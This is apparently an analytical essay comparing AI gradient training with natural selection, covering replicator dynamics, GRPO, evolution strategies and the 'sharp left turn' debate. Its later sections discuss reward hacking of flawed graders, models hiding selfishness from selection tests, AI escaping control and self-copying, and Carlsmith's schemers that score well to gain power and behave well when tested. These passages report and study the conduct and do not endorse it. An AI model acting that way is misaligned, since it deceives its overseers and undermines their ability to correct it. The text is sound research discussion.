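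They illustrated the problem with matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and loses otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. A policy gradient learner's probability of playing heads became so high that it was slow to switch to tails. They then added a third action that always loses. The learner's shortfall, compared with playing the best single action throughout, grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, an older algorithm that matches the corrected method in this simple setting.

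The team also trained neural networks on two small versions of poker and a bidding game called Goofspiel, reversing the rewards at intervals. The corrected method approached equilibrium faster than the ordinary policy gradient in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán's monograph lists the softmax policy gradient as the counterpart of multiplicative weights (another name for Hedge), but Hennes and colleagues show in their derivation that this holds only for the corrected version.

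The same correction follows from the general principle behind natural gradient methods. An ordinary gradient gives the direction that raises the payoff most for a given change in the scores. A natural gradient instead measures change in the probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large change in a rare action's score barely alters the policy's behavior, so the natural gradient allows it. With one score per action, this cancels the factor pᵢ exactly.

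Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, reviews the corresponding result for evolution. If the payoffs are the slopes of some function of the population's shares, the replicator equation moves the population up that function's natural gradient. With fixed payoffs, the function is the average payoff. In a game, the function may be different or may not exist, which is consistent with the earlier example, where free-riders spread and the average payoff fell.

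All these matches are exact only when each situation has its own scores. A neural network uses one set of weights to produce the scores for every situation, so an update that makes a reply more likely in one conversation also changes replies in others. Neural Replicator Dynamics applies the natural gradient only to the final conversion of scores into probabilities and uses ordinary gradients for the rest of the network.

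Terms that engineers add to the reward can change both the speed of learning and the policy it settles on. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and favours actions with higher estimates. In the limit of small learning steps, one version follows a replicator equation with an extra term that, like mutation, pushes the action probabilities towards equality. A constant called the temperature sets the strength of this term. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.2, the learner settles into choosing the better action about 99.3% of the time. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to games in which the players' actions change the situation they face.

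The penalty that developers often use on language models pulls the policy back towards its starting point instead of towards equal probabilities. If the better answer starts at 1% and the penalty's strength is 0.2, the best achievable policy gives that answer a probability of only 60%. The worse answer keeps the other 40% however long training lasts, even though it earns no reward. Someone who looked only at the payoffs would expect it to disappear.

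### When several policies learn at once

Payoffs change during training if the other players are learning too. The simplest case is self-play, in which a policy plays against copies of itself, as in a population where everyone uses the same mixed strategy. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that, in symmetric games, a state that gives every action some probability is asymptotically stable under the policy gradient exactly when it is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. They also proved that every evolutionarily stable strategy in such games is asymptotically stable under the policy gradient, according to Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*.

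In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, if a policy plays Hawk with probability x against a copy of itself, Hawk earns 1 − 2x more than Dove. The policy gradient changes x at the rate 2x²(1 − x)²(1 − 2x), and the replicator equation at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). The rates have the same sign everywhere, so both lead to x = ½. At x = 0.2 the rates are about 0.031 and 0.096. A biologist using the replicator equation would therefore correctly predict where this policy ends up, but not when it gets there.

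The result changes if two separate policies learn against each other. Bernasconi and colleagues showed that, in suitable coordinates, a small set of possible starting points for the pair keeps the same volume as both policies learn. The set can stretch and twist, but it can't shrink to a point, so the pair cannot converge to an equilibrium in which both players give every action some probability. The replicator equation, which describes selection, has the same limitation with two populations.

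In Hawk-Dove, if one of two separate learners plays Hawk slightly more than half of the time, the other does better by playing Dove, which makes Hawk still better for the first. One ends up playing Hawk and the other Dove, as Selten's result about distinct roles would suggest. In matching pennies, the learners can't settle this way because the only equilibrium is for both to choose each side half of the time. Instead, they circle that equilibrium or drift towards the edges of the strategy space. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, Bernasconi and colleagues found that learners with nearby starting points could end far apart, which suggests chaos.

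With finite steps, policies can drift away from equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors from a point near the equilibrium. After 2,000 steps of size 0.1, one player's probability of choosing rock had moved from 0.4 to 0.138, and the pair was drifting away from equal probabilities. Since both policies rotate together, a developer who recorded only how well each did against the other would see no change and might conclude that training had finished. To detect the movement, the developer has to measure how much a new opponent could win against the current policy.

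Larger populations also raise the question of who plays whom. Russell and colleagues studied policy gradient learners in a prisoner's dilemma where partners can separate. Two cooperators get *b* each, and two defectors get *c* each. If only one defects, the defector gets *b* + *c* and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore adds *c* to an agent's payoff whatever its partner does. Each policy is just a probability of cooperating. If agents change partners every round, or never do, the whole population moves to defection.

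The team then considered a rule under which two agents stay together only if both cooperated. For two rounds of play, the total advantage of cooperating is

*b* × Var − 2*c*,

where Var is the variance in the population's probabilities of cooperating. The variance matters because cooperating helps an agent to keep a cooperative partner, and this is worth something only if a replacement would probably be less cooperative. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, cooperation grows if the variance is above 0.067. If half of the agents cooperate 20% of the time and half 80%, the variance is 0.09 and cooperating gains 0.07. If all of them cooperate half of the time, the variance is zero and cooperating loses 0.2. The opposite rule, which keeps together only pairs who both defected, gives the same formula for two rounds. In that case, a cooperator escapes from bad partners and a defector may be stuck with one.

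This is close to Hamilton's rule, but here the partner rule creates the correlation between partners during play, and the condition depends on the population's diversity as well as on payoffs. A policy may cooperate because of how varied the other learners were, and a reader could not tell this from the payoff table or the policy itself.

Chance can also supply the variance. When all agents began at 50%, a higher learning rate allowed a group of cooperators to form, because large random steps pushed the policies apart. The equation for average behaviour misses this because it keeps identical agents identical. Large steps here create the conditions under which cooperation is advantageous, whereas in Börgers and Sarin's model they caused accidents that hid the effect of the payoffs.

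### Mutation, gradients and the Price equation

The results so far concern probabilities of actions. Two others compare selection with gradient training at the level of a network's weights.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues (2021) studied training by random mutation, in which an algorithm adds a small random number to every weight and keeps or rejects the new network according to its error. They proved that, in the limit of small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. Averaged over many runs, the noise cancels and the weights follow the gradient.

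The simplest rule, which keeps a mutation only if it lowers the error, shows why. A tiny mutation changes the error only through its uphill or downhill movement. The rule discards the uphill mutations and keeps the downhill ones, along with any sideways movement they include. Sideways movements are equally likely in either direction, so they cancel on average, leaving a downhill step of about 0.4 times the typical size of the mutation in a single weight. The average path therefore follows the gradient even though the algorithm never calculates it.

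This is good evidence that selection and gradient descent can produce similar changes in a network for similar reasons. It doesn't show that they are equally efficient, and it covers only small mutations. A mutation large enough to jump across a region of high error could reach networks that gradient descent would not.

Frank (2025) makes a broader comparison in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolutionary change, divides the change in a population's average trait into a part due to differences in success and a part due to changes in the trait between parent and offspring. The first part equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of relative success against the trait.

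Suppose half of a population of bargaining bots demands 4 items, with a relative success of 0.9, and the other half demands 6, with a relative success of 1.1. The average demand is 5. After one round of selection, the shares are 45% and 55%, so the average rises to 5.1. Multiplying the variance in demand, which is 1, by the slope of relative success, which is 0.1 per item demanded, gives the same increase of 0.1.

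Now imagine a population whose members are all nearly identical. The slope across the population becomes the gradient at a single point, and the formula describes one set of weights moving uphill. Frank writes the general form as

Δθ = **M f** + **b** + ξ.

Here θ stands for the parameters and **f** for the force towards better performance, typically the gradient. **M** rescales the movement in each direction, **b** covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In evolution, **M** is the variation present in the population, while in training engineers choose it when they choose an algorithm. The replicator equation and the ordinary policy gradient differ in **M**, since they respond to the same payoffs but scale the response differently.

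Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, a standard way to find a function's minimum. Nobody explains the output of Newton's method by its strategies or interests. So the fact that a training process fits the Price equation can't by itself justify explaining the trained policy that way. The equation is more useful for identifying exactly where two processes differ.

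### When there is a game at all

In much training, a policy's success doesn't depend on what other policies do. If a model answers arithmetic questions and a program checks the answers, a policy's average reward is the same whatever other policies exist. In the definition of evolutionary stability, E(S, T) then doesn't depend on T, and a strategy is stable if it earns more than the alternatives. For a network that changes in small steps, the alternatives within reach are mostly nearby settings of the weights, so being stable means being at a local optimum. Game theory would add nothing to the explanation, although one could still call the policy a strategy.

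The negotiation bot of 2017 trained with a partner that responded to each message, so a strategic description of the conversation makes sense. But the partner's weights stayed frozen, so the reward was fixed in the sense that any given policy earned the same average throughout training. Training searched for the best reply to that one partner and never tested whether the bot's tactics would still work once partners adapted to them.

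Self-play restores the dependence, since each improvement in the policy also changes its opponent. So does a grader that learns alongside the policy. Suppose a grader has time to check either the citations in a report or the arithmetic, and the policy can save effort by being careless about one of them. The policy earns more if the grader checks the other part, and the grader earns more if it finds the carelessness. This is matching pennies between separate learners, so plain policy gradients can't settle at the equilibrium, where each learner chooses each option half the time. A developer might find careless citations one week and careless arithmetic another, and neither finding would reveal a lasting preference. If the grader's weights were fixed, the same policy would learn which part goes unchecked and keep neglecting it.

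A third arrangement resembles competition but isn't a contest between agents. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a language model writes several answers to one prompt. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average and, in the original version, divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and score one point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers each get a credit of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and the update makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

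The replicator equation also describes growth in proportion to success above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation brings the policy gradient closer to it. In the earlier example with payoffs of 1 and 0, a better answer that appears 1% of the time would grow at a rate of about 0.002 in a very large group, ten times faster than under the ordinary policy gradient and a fifth as fast as under the replicator equation. In a group of eight, though, the better answer would be missing about 92% of the time.

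The variants in this process are answers, which all come from the same weights and don't produce the next group of answers. An update changes the network, which may then answer quite different prompts differently. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a single policy gradient learner can be seen as a population of simple agents that each always take one action, because the formula for the change in the learner's scores has the same form as the replicator equation for the change in shares. But the scores aren't shares, and converting them into probabilities introduces the extra factor that makes rare actions spread so slowly.

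Scoring answers against their group's average doesn't create a game either. A correct answer gets more credit than an incorrect one whatever else is in the group, and the average changes only the amounts. A game between answers would arise if a grader compared them directly and scored each by how many others it beat. Answer A might then beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and the best answer would depend on what the model usually writes. For whole policies to compete, developers would have to train several networks and give more weight to those that scored best, rather than update one network on its own answers.

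## Where gradient training differs from natural selection

The replicator equation describes how success changes the frequency of a behaviour, but not where new behaviour comes from or who decides what counts as success. Gradient training and natural selection differ in both respects, and in several others that affect how far biologists' explanations apply to trained policies.

### Mutations and calculated steps

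Mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas a gradient update follows a calculated direction of improvement. If the mutations are small, both methods move a network along the same path on average, but at very different speeds. Suppose a network has a million weights and a mutation changes each by a random amount of typical size σ. The mutation's length (the square root of the summed squares) is then about 1,000σ. If an algorithm keeps only mutations that lower the error, the network moves downhill by an average of about 0.4σ per mutation tried. A gradient step of the same length goes about 2,500 times as far downhill.

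Explaining small features by selection is safer in networks than in animals. A biologist who finds a badly designed organ may suspect that the mutation needed to improve it never occurred. Gradient descent doesn't have to wait for a mutation, because if a slight change to some of the weights would lower the error, the next update moves them that way. A feature that survives long training therefore probably helps, makes no difference, or could disappear only if the network first got worse. Strategic descriptions are also safer, because a policy that has trained for a long time is probably a better reply to its training partners than similar policies would be.

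Reinforcement learning shares some of the blindness of natural selection. Each update calculates how to make the answers the model tried more or less probable, without using any information about better answers it never wrote. Variation among the answers therefore plays the role of mutation, although a pretrained model's attempts are far better than random ones. With or without reinforcement learning, gradient training calculates only one small step at a time, so the calculation gives no reason to think that the resulting system plans.

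### One network, with credit for each weight

A population can include some animals that always attack and others that never do. A single network has only one policy, so if it sometimes bargains hard and sometimes gives in, it must be responding to a cue or choosing at random. Researchers can look for the cue by changing the prompt. But part of the argument from evolutionary stability does not apply, because training does not test the network's strategy against rivals unless developers train it against other learners or copies of itself.

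Gradient training changes a single model instead of selecting among a population, which slightly strengthens the case for intentional explanation. The changes accumulate in the same system that acts, as they do when an animal learns, so Dretske's account of how learning gives inner states a role fits training better than it fits evolution.

Organisms also pass on genes in bundles. Suppose one mutation raises fitness by 5% and a neighbouring one on the same chromosome lowers it by 1%. Offspring usually inherit both, so the harmful mutation spreads with the useful one. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each weight, so a single update can strengthen a useful feature and weaken a harmful one.

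This precision is greatest when the training data specify the correct output. In reinforcement learning, the reward often applies to a whole answer, so something like hitchhiking can occur by chance. In the earlier GRPO example, two right answers each got a credit of 1.73 and six wrong ones each got −0.58. A polite opening phrase that has no effect on correctness might appear in both right answers and three of the wrong ones. Its total credit would then be about 1.7, and the update would make it more probable. Such accidents tend to cancel over many groups, but some may remain after a short training run. Explaining a phrase by selection therefore requires evidence that the phrase affected the reward.

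Fine-grained credit also gives us less reason to assume that one goal organises the whole policy. If training can adjust the response to each kind of question almost separately, a large collection of narrow habits may score as well as a general aim. The negotiation bot's repetition of its demands looks like one such habit. Training on varied tasks makes such a collection less likely, because its habits would have to cover every case, but doesn't rule it out.

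### The argument from human evolution

The best-known comparison between training and evolution concerns human goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and Nate Soares, in an essay of the same year, argued that natural selection favoured our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, yet people don't have this as a goal. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and they couldn't have reasoned about gene frequencies. Later humans could, but they still didn't adopt fitness as their aim, and they invented condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI system on an exact measure of success won't make it pursue that measure in new situations.

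*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes's 2025 review of this debate, quotes both authors on why abilities might carry over to new situations when goals don't. (The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when a system's abilities improve suddenly and its good behaviour doesn't keep up.) Yudkowsky's reason is that the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer are will go hungry in any era. A taste for sugar caused no comparable failure among people who rarely found any, so selection did not replace it with a taste for whatever maximises offspring.

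If this is right, a long history of success is decent evidence that a system's beliefs, if it has any, are accurate, but poor evidence about which goal those beliefs serve. The argument thus counts against saying that a model wants whatever training rewarded, but Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a capable model to want something. That expectation needs its own support, which the human case provides only if trained networks resemble humans in the relevant way.

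In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope points out that natural selection changed the genome, which builds both a brain that learns and the reward circuitry that makes sugar pleasant and injury painful. A person's values then come from years of learning in a particular environment. Once we know how someone's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the person has experienced, we learn nothing more about their values from facts about evolution. Gradient descent has no such intermediate stage, because it directly changes the network that produces the behaviour. Pope therefore thinks that a child's learning is a better model for AI training than the evolution of the species.

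He adds that selection could not have given our ancestors fitness as a goal. Nobody then had the concept, so nobody valued it more than anyone else did, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. In weighing the evidence about how goals relate to training, he once gave roughly 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to human evolution and the rest to other sources. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

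In a second essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope compared how fast brains learn with how fast evolution works. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Pope thinks this speedup explains the sudden rise in human abilities and has no counterpart in AI training, where developers already put most of their computing power into one large network's learning.

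He also rejects the comparison between modern life and a model's release to the public. People today learned in a different environment from people on the ancient savannah, so the two groups are like two networks trained on different data. A test of what happens after training would have to follow one trained system into a new situation.

Pope's reply defeats any direct inference from people's use of condoms to AI, but it does not show that models want what training rewards, and he doesn't claim that it does. His example is a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuitry as strongly as possible and also kill a relative. Most people would refuse to press it, because they want the things that experience taught them to love. On this view, learned goals differ from reward but have an understandable connection to it. Someone who grew up with dogs and was fond of them will probably not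 want a world without dogs, however powerful that person becomes.

The line between building a learner and building a policy is less clear than Pope suggests. A genome can count as a policy in a broad sense, since it determines how an animal will behave given everything that happens to it. Language models also learn within a conversation, changing their approach to a long task as they read instructions and try things, without any change to their weights. Training has then selected a way of learning as well as a set of responses, and what the model pursues late in the task may depend on what it encountered earlier. The gap between the levels is still much smaller than in evolution, because training can also reward what the model does at the end of the task.

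Other critics dispute whether humans are an example of failure. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that human intelligence enormously increased our species' genetic success. If intelligence usually stopped serving reproduction, he wrote, we should expect to find the remains of other clever species that died out. The absence of such remains is weak evidence, since few species may ever have come close to building cities. Katja Grace takes a similar view to Cannell. By Byrnes's summary, both grant that most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to replace the population, but answer that people still have some children and mostly still want them. Byrnes himself argues that people don't explicitly want to spread their genes, because if they did, they would pay heavily to become sperm donors.

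Whether evolution succeeded with humans also depends on how one describes its target. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier heritable molecule, that would be a triumph if the target was passing on heritable traits, but a complete failure if it was passing on DNA. Selection never distinguished between the two descriptions because there was no alternative to DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives a more practical reason not to try to settle the question, which is that broad analogies are less useful now that there are trained systems to examine. Similarly, most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody would use that fact to estimate the toll of a particular war when there were reports from the front.

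### Adaptations, rewards and goals

LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who separate fitness from goals by arguing that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection leaves an animal with mechanisms that worked for its ancestors, but cannot adjust the animal's behaviour to each new situation. Human taste buds, for example, still respond to sugar and fat much as they did when both were scarce. If taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

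For a policy, this means the network runs routines that earned reward in training and will keep running them where they earn none. This explains the behaviour by selection, without claiming anything about what the model wants. It fits how the negotiation bots behaved with human partners.

But a system can execute adaptations and pursue goals at the same time. A chess program only executes instructions, yet we can predict its moves well by taking Dennett's intentional stance. Hunger is an adaptation, and it makes a person plan a route to a shop and try another when the first is closed. When Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers", they rule out fitness as the organism's goal, but not food, safety or company. Likewise, saying that a model "just executes learned routines" doesn't contradict an intentional explanation of its behavior. Whether that explanation is right depends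 on whether one of those routines represents outcomes and chooses actions to bring them about.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that a machine learning policy that has earned a lot of reward need not represent reward, let alone want it, because reward only changes the weights. Pope quotes Turner as suggesting that values might form because reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, so a child who thinks of lollipops just before enjoying one may come to value lollipops. A person who never thinks about reproductive fitness can't come to value it in this way, even if evolution favoured it. Byrnes says that he doesn't want to take cocaine, though it would strongly stimulate his reward circuitry, and that any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts otherwise is wrong.

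Turner's argument shows that rewarding a model's behavior in training does not imply that the model wants reward. The best reply starts from his own account of how values form. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but a modern language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and can work out that a program will grade its answer. It may think about the grader while it works. If thinking about the grader leads to a higher score, training strengthens that thinking, and the model could come to aim at reward through the same process that makes a child love lollipops.

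How strongly training would favour such a thought depends on how often it increases reward. Suppose 2% of the tests in a coding course contain mistakes. A model that always writes what the user wants passes 98% of the tests, and one that aims at passing passes all of them, an average advantage of 0.02. In the two-action case, with rewards of 1 and 0, a policy gradient took 54 units of time to raise the probability of the better action from 1% to 50%. With an advantage of 0.02, it would take about 2,700. Training therefore does favour aiming at the grader, but if the grader is nearly always right, training might end before this pressure had much effect, whereas careless grading would make the pressure much stronger.

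Byrnes also replies with a point about groups. Individuals commonly resist the most direct ways of stimulating their reward circuitry, yet over time societies have produced ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl, all of which act on innate drives more directly than what came before. He suspects that cultures with enough time and technology tend to move in this direction. His evidence is a list of striking cases, and he does not count the inventions that go the other way. If he is right, Turner's point holds for one trained system but may fail for a long series of systems that learn from one another.

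### Goals that come from human text

Pretraining has no close counterpart in natural selection, since animals aren't born with the habits of another species. Before a language model receives any reward, it has learned to continue texts by people who were bargaining, flattering, apologising and making plans. These texts contain goal-directed behaviour because their writers had goals.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist suggests that most of the search for a good policy happens in pretraining, which copies the steps people take when they solve problems. A little reinforcement learning then steers the result. She thinks this is much safer than searching all possible programs for the one that gets the most reward, because that search could find a program that tricks people into rewarding it. The usual penalty for moving away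 from the pretrained policy also becomes very large for answers that the pretrained model would almost never give.

A rough calculation shows what she means. Suppose a pretrained model makes an insincere demand in one negotiation out of 16, and reinforcement learning makes it do so in every negotiation. Training has in effect selected one kind of opening out of 16, which takes four yes-or-no choices. Specifying one particular hundred-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000, with every word equally likely, would take about 1,560 such choices. The reward therefore explains why the tactic became usual, but very little about how the model was able to produce it.

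Pretraining therefore weakens explanations that attribute a model's behaviour to selection by reward. A researcher who finds a model bluffing has to check whether, and how often, the pretrained version also bluffed. Pretraining also makes intentional descriptions more likely to predict the model's behaviour, since behaviour copied from agents tends to follow the same patterns as theirs. But those predictions may be right for the wrong reason. A model can continue a liar's speech accurately because lies follow one another in recognisable ways, and stop behaving like a liar as soon as the conversation no longer resembles one with a liar in it.

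The pessimist in the dialogue answers that further training rewards whatever seems good to human raters, so the model would appear to succeed whether or not it had the intended aims. He is right that we can't tell from good ratings whether it has them. The optimist's case also depends on reinforcement learning remaining a small part of training, because the more of a model's skill comes from reward, the less its human starting point limits what it might learn.

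### Breeding for a chosen target

Gradient training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, in that developers decide what counts as success. They write down a reward or collect ratings, and they choose the situations in which the model trains. In nature, nobody fixes the standard in advance, and which traits help depends on the environment. Dark moths, for example, survive better than pale ones on sooty trees but worse once the air clears.

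A farmer who keeps the calves of the best milkers is breeding for milk. Calling this selection for fitness, because the best milkers leave the most calves, would obscure what the farmer is doing. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* applies the same reasoning to humans. Selection favoured ancestors who found food, attracted mates, made allies and avoided disease, and people do want food, mates, allies and health. Described this way, what selection favoured is fairly close to what people want. Kaj Sotala has defended a similar view, that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what is selected.

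The dialogue's pessimist gives examples of how breeding can also go wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for small group size got insects that ate larvae, when they might have expected insects that restrained their breeding. Choosing the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. In each case the animals met the breeder's criterion in a way the breeder hadn't thought of. The criterion still explains the result very well, once someone has noticed that cannibalism satisfies the first criterion and bullying satisfies the second.

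A chosen target strengthens selection explanations because developers can read the criterion, and it helps strategic description because the payoffs are on record. But it doesn't give the breeder's purpose to the animal. A dog may want its owner's affection, and a breeder may have chosen its parents for that trait, but the dog has no wish to satisfy a breed standard. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes Darwin on a further limit in *On the Origin of Species*: human breeders "can act only on external and visible characters". Reward usually has this limit too, because it depends on what the model wrote, even though gradient descent alters every weight.

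Byrnes looks for an analogy that keeps what is right in both positions. He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed lessons about it. In his view, the genome corresponds to the code that runs the training, and a human lifetime to the training itself. Evolution would then be, at most, like an automated search over a few of the code's settings.

He therefore imagines a designer called Ev, who made humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, including pain at injury and pleasure in sweet food. She tested the design in the Africa of that time, made adjustments, and left. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some take drugs to change the appetites and attention she gave them. Others satisfy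 their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. All the drives she installed remain, but she would have struggled to predict what people did with them.

Ev knew the drives in full detail because she wrote them, but she did not know what situations people would create for themselves. Byrnes thinks AI developers could be in her position if their systems can generate ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on the results without supervision, since each discovery opens up options that training never covered. If he is right, an intentional explanation could be true of such a system at every stage, and a developer who knew its entire training history might still fail to predict its later aims.

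Much then depends on how long the designer stays away. Ev was absent for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch and correct their systems. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses Ev's absence to reconcile the evolution analogy with Pope's criticism of it, and treats the time a learner spends without close, meaningful feedback as a kind of slack. Current training leaves little slack, as Pope says, but a system that worked alone for months would have a lot more. The story of Ev can't show how much slack is dangerous, because Byrnes invented both the designer and her surprise. But it does suggest measuring how far a system's aims change between corrections.

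### Evolution strategies for language models

Some developers train networks with evolution strategies, which are closer to natural selection. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds a different small random change to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on the task. It then averages the changes, weighted by score, and adds the result to the original weights. For example, if raising a weight by 0.1 scores 7 and lowering it by 0.1 scores 5, the weighted average is (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.1, so the weight goes up.

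In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first successful use of this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, without reducing the number of dimensions searched. Many researchers had believed that it could not work for networks as large as modern language models, because random changes can go in so many directions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues present it as a viable and fundamentally different alternative to reinforcement learning.

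The main difference is that ordinary reinforcement learning varies the answers, while an evolution strategy varies the weights. In reinforcement learning, one set of weights produces several answers, and the algorithm uses backpropagation (which calculates how each weight affects an output) to make the better ones more likely. An evolution strategy scores each altered copy of the weights on its overall performance, much as an organism succeeds or fails with all its genes, so the algorithm doesn't have to calculate how much each word or weight contributed.

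Selection can then favour a policy for a property other than its own score. Suppose one setting of the weights earns 10, but half of the slightly altered copies around it earn nothing and the other half earn 10. Another setting earns 8, as do all the copies around it. A method that compared only the settings themselves would favour the first. An evolution strategy compares the average reward of the copies, which is 5 for the first and 8 for the second, so it favours the second. A biologist would recognise this as selection for robustness to mutation. It would be wrong to explain the resulting policy as the one that earned the most reward.

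The method still differs from evolution in other ways. The algorithm merges the copies into one network after every round, so they leave no separate lines of descent. When the random changes are very small, the average step also follows the ordinary gradient of the expected reward. The success of Qiu and colleagues therefore doesn't make intentional explanation any more or less appropriate for the models they trained. It shows that developers can train a large language model with blind variation instead of calculated credit, so the use of gradients can't be what decides whether a policy has goals.

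### Selection among whole models

Selection can also act on finished models. Companies keep some and retire others, customers prefer certain products, and engineers build new systems on the most successful old ones. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process meets Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in success. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism arises only in special circumstances, so Hendrycks expected competition to favour AI systems that protect themselves and seek power.

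Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions can hold but deny that the conclusion follows. The conditions can be met no matter who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The result depends on who controls reproduction. AI systems are domesticated in this sense as long as people decide which models to copy, release and develop further. They could still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

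Their second argument is that AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Organisms mostly inherit from their parents, while AI companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Natural variation usually comes in small steps, but engineers can replace a whole design at once. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so copying errors are unlikely to produce useful variation. New varieties come mainly from people who have some idea of what their changes will do.

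Boudry and Friederich think that treating a replicator as a selfish agent helps mainly when no real agent is doing the selecting. They call it gratuitous to say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears, since people like floppy ears and choose accordingly. By that rule, anyone explaining why a company's models are polite should look at what the company wanted before attributing an agenda to the models.

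Markets are harder to classify, because customers and companies choose deliberately but nobody chooses the overall result. If users returned more often to chatbots that flatter them, and companies based their next models on the popular ones, flattery would spread although no one set out to produce it. Early farmers changed their animals in much the same way, just by keeping the ones they liked. Boudry and Friederich allow that it can be useful to treat a superstition or a catchy tune as a selfish replicator when people copy it without reflection, particularly if it works against their interests. Flattery could qualify for the same reason. Treating it this way would explain how it spread, but would not show whether any of the chatbots wanted to be copied.

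Selection of this kind is also slow. Choosing the best of eight models once a year for ten years amounts to 30 yes-or-no choices. Those are enough to make an existing trait common but far too few to build a complex one, so complex traits would have to come from training. Hendrycks expects AI generations to turn over much faster than biological ones, which would increase the number of choices, but each generation would still need a separate test of success.

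A clever system might understand how people select models and hide the traits they reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to hide selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to explain. Their reply answers the claim that selection creates selfishness, but leaves open how selection affects selfishness that comes from another source. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models are selfish and two of those conceal it. If a test of visible behaviour removes the other eight, the share of selfish models falls from 10% to about 2%, and all the selfish models that remain conceal their selfishness. This can happen without gradual evolution because the test detects only visible selfishness.

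Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear that AI systems could escape human control and copy themselves, which they compare to domestic animals going feral. If the copies varied and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour whatever helped them persist, and it would be as reasonable to describe them as competitors with survival strategies as it is for bacteria. Even then, the selection might not be blind, because systems that understood their situation could choose which changes to make to their successors, as breeders do. An explanation of those successors would then have to begin with what the earlier systems were trying to achieve.

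## Training experiments: the same reward, different goals

Two policies that behave identically throughout training receive the same reward, even if they pursue different goals and would act differently elsewhere. But other factors also affect which policy training produces. For example, the small network whose two inputs always matched ended up with different final weights depending on its initial weights. Researchers can therefore hold the reward fixed, change something else about training, and see whether behaviour in new situations changes.

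### Several goals, one score

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes several kinds of goal that could lead to the same high score. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects it meets in training. A model that wants gold coins and a model that wants any gold object would both score well. A model that understands how its training works could also score well with other goals. It might want the reward itself, or it might have an unrelated long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and collect coins because a good record will help it gain power later. Carlsmith uses "schemer" only for this last kind of model, rather than for any model that covertly pursues unintended goals.

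Suppose the developers make gold cupcakes easier to reach than coins, but still reward only coins. The model that wants gold objects takes the cupcakes, and its score falls. The other three keep collecting coins. Letting the models alter the recorded score might distinguish the model that wants reward from the one that wants coins, but a schemer that suspected a test would leave the record alone. New situations can rule out some goals, but the hardest to rule out are those that give the model a reason to do well on tests.

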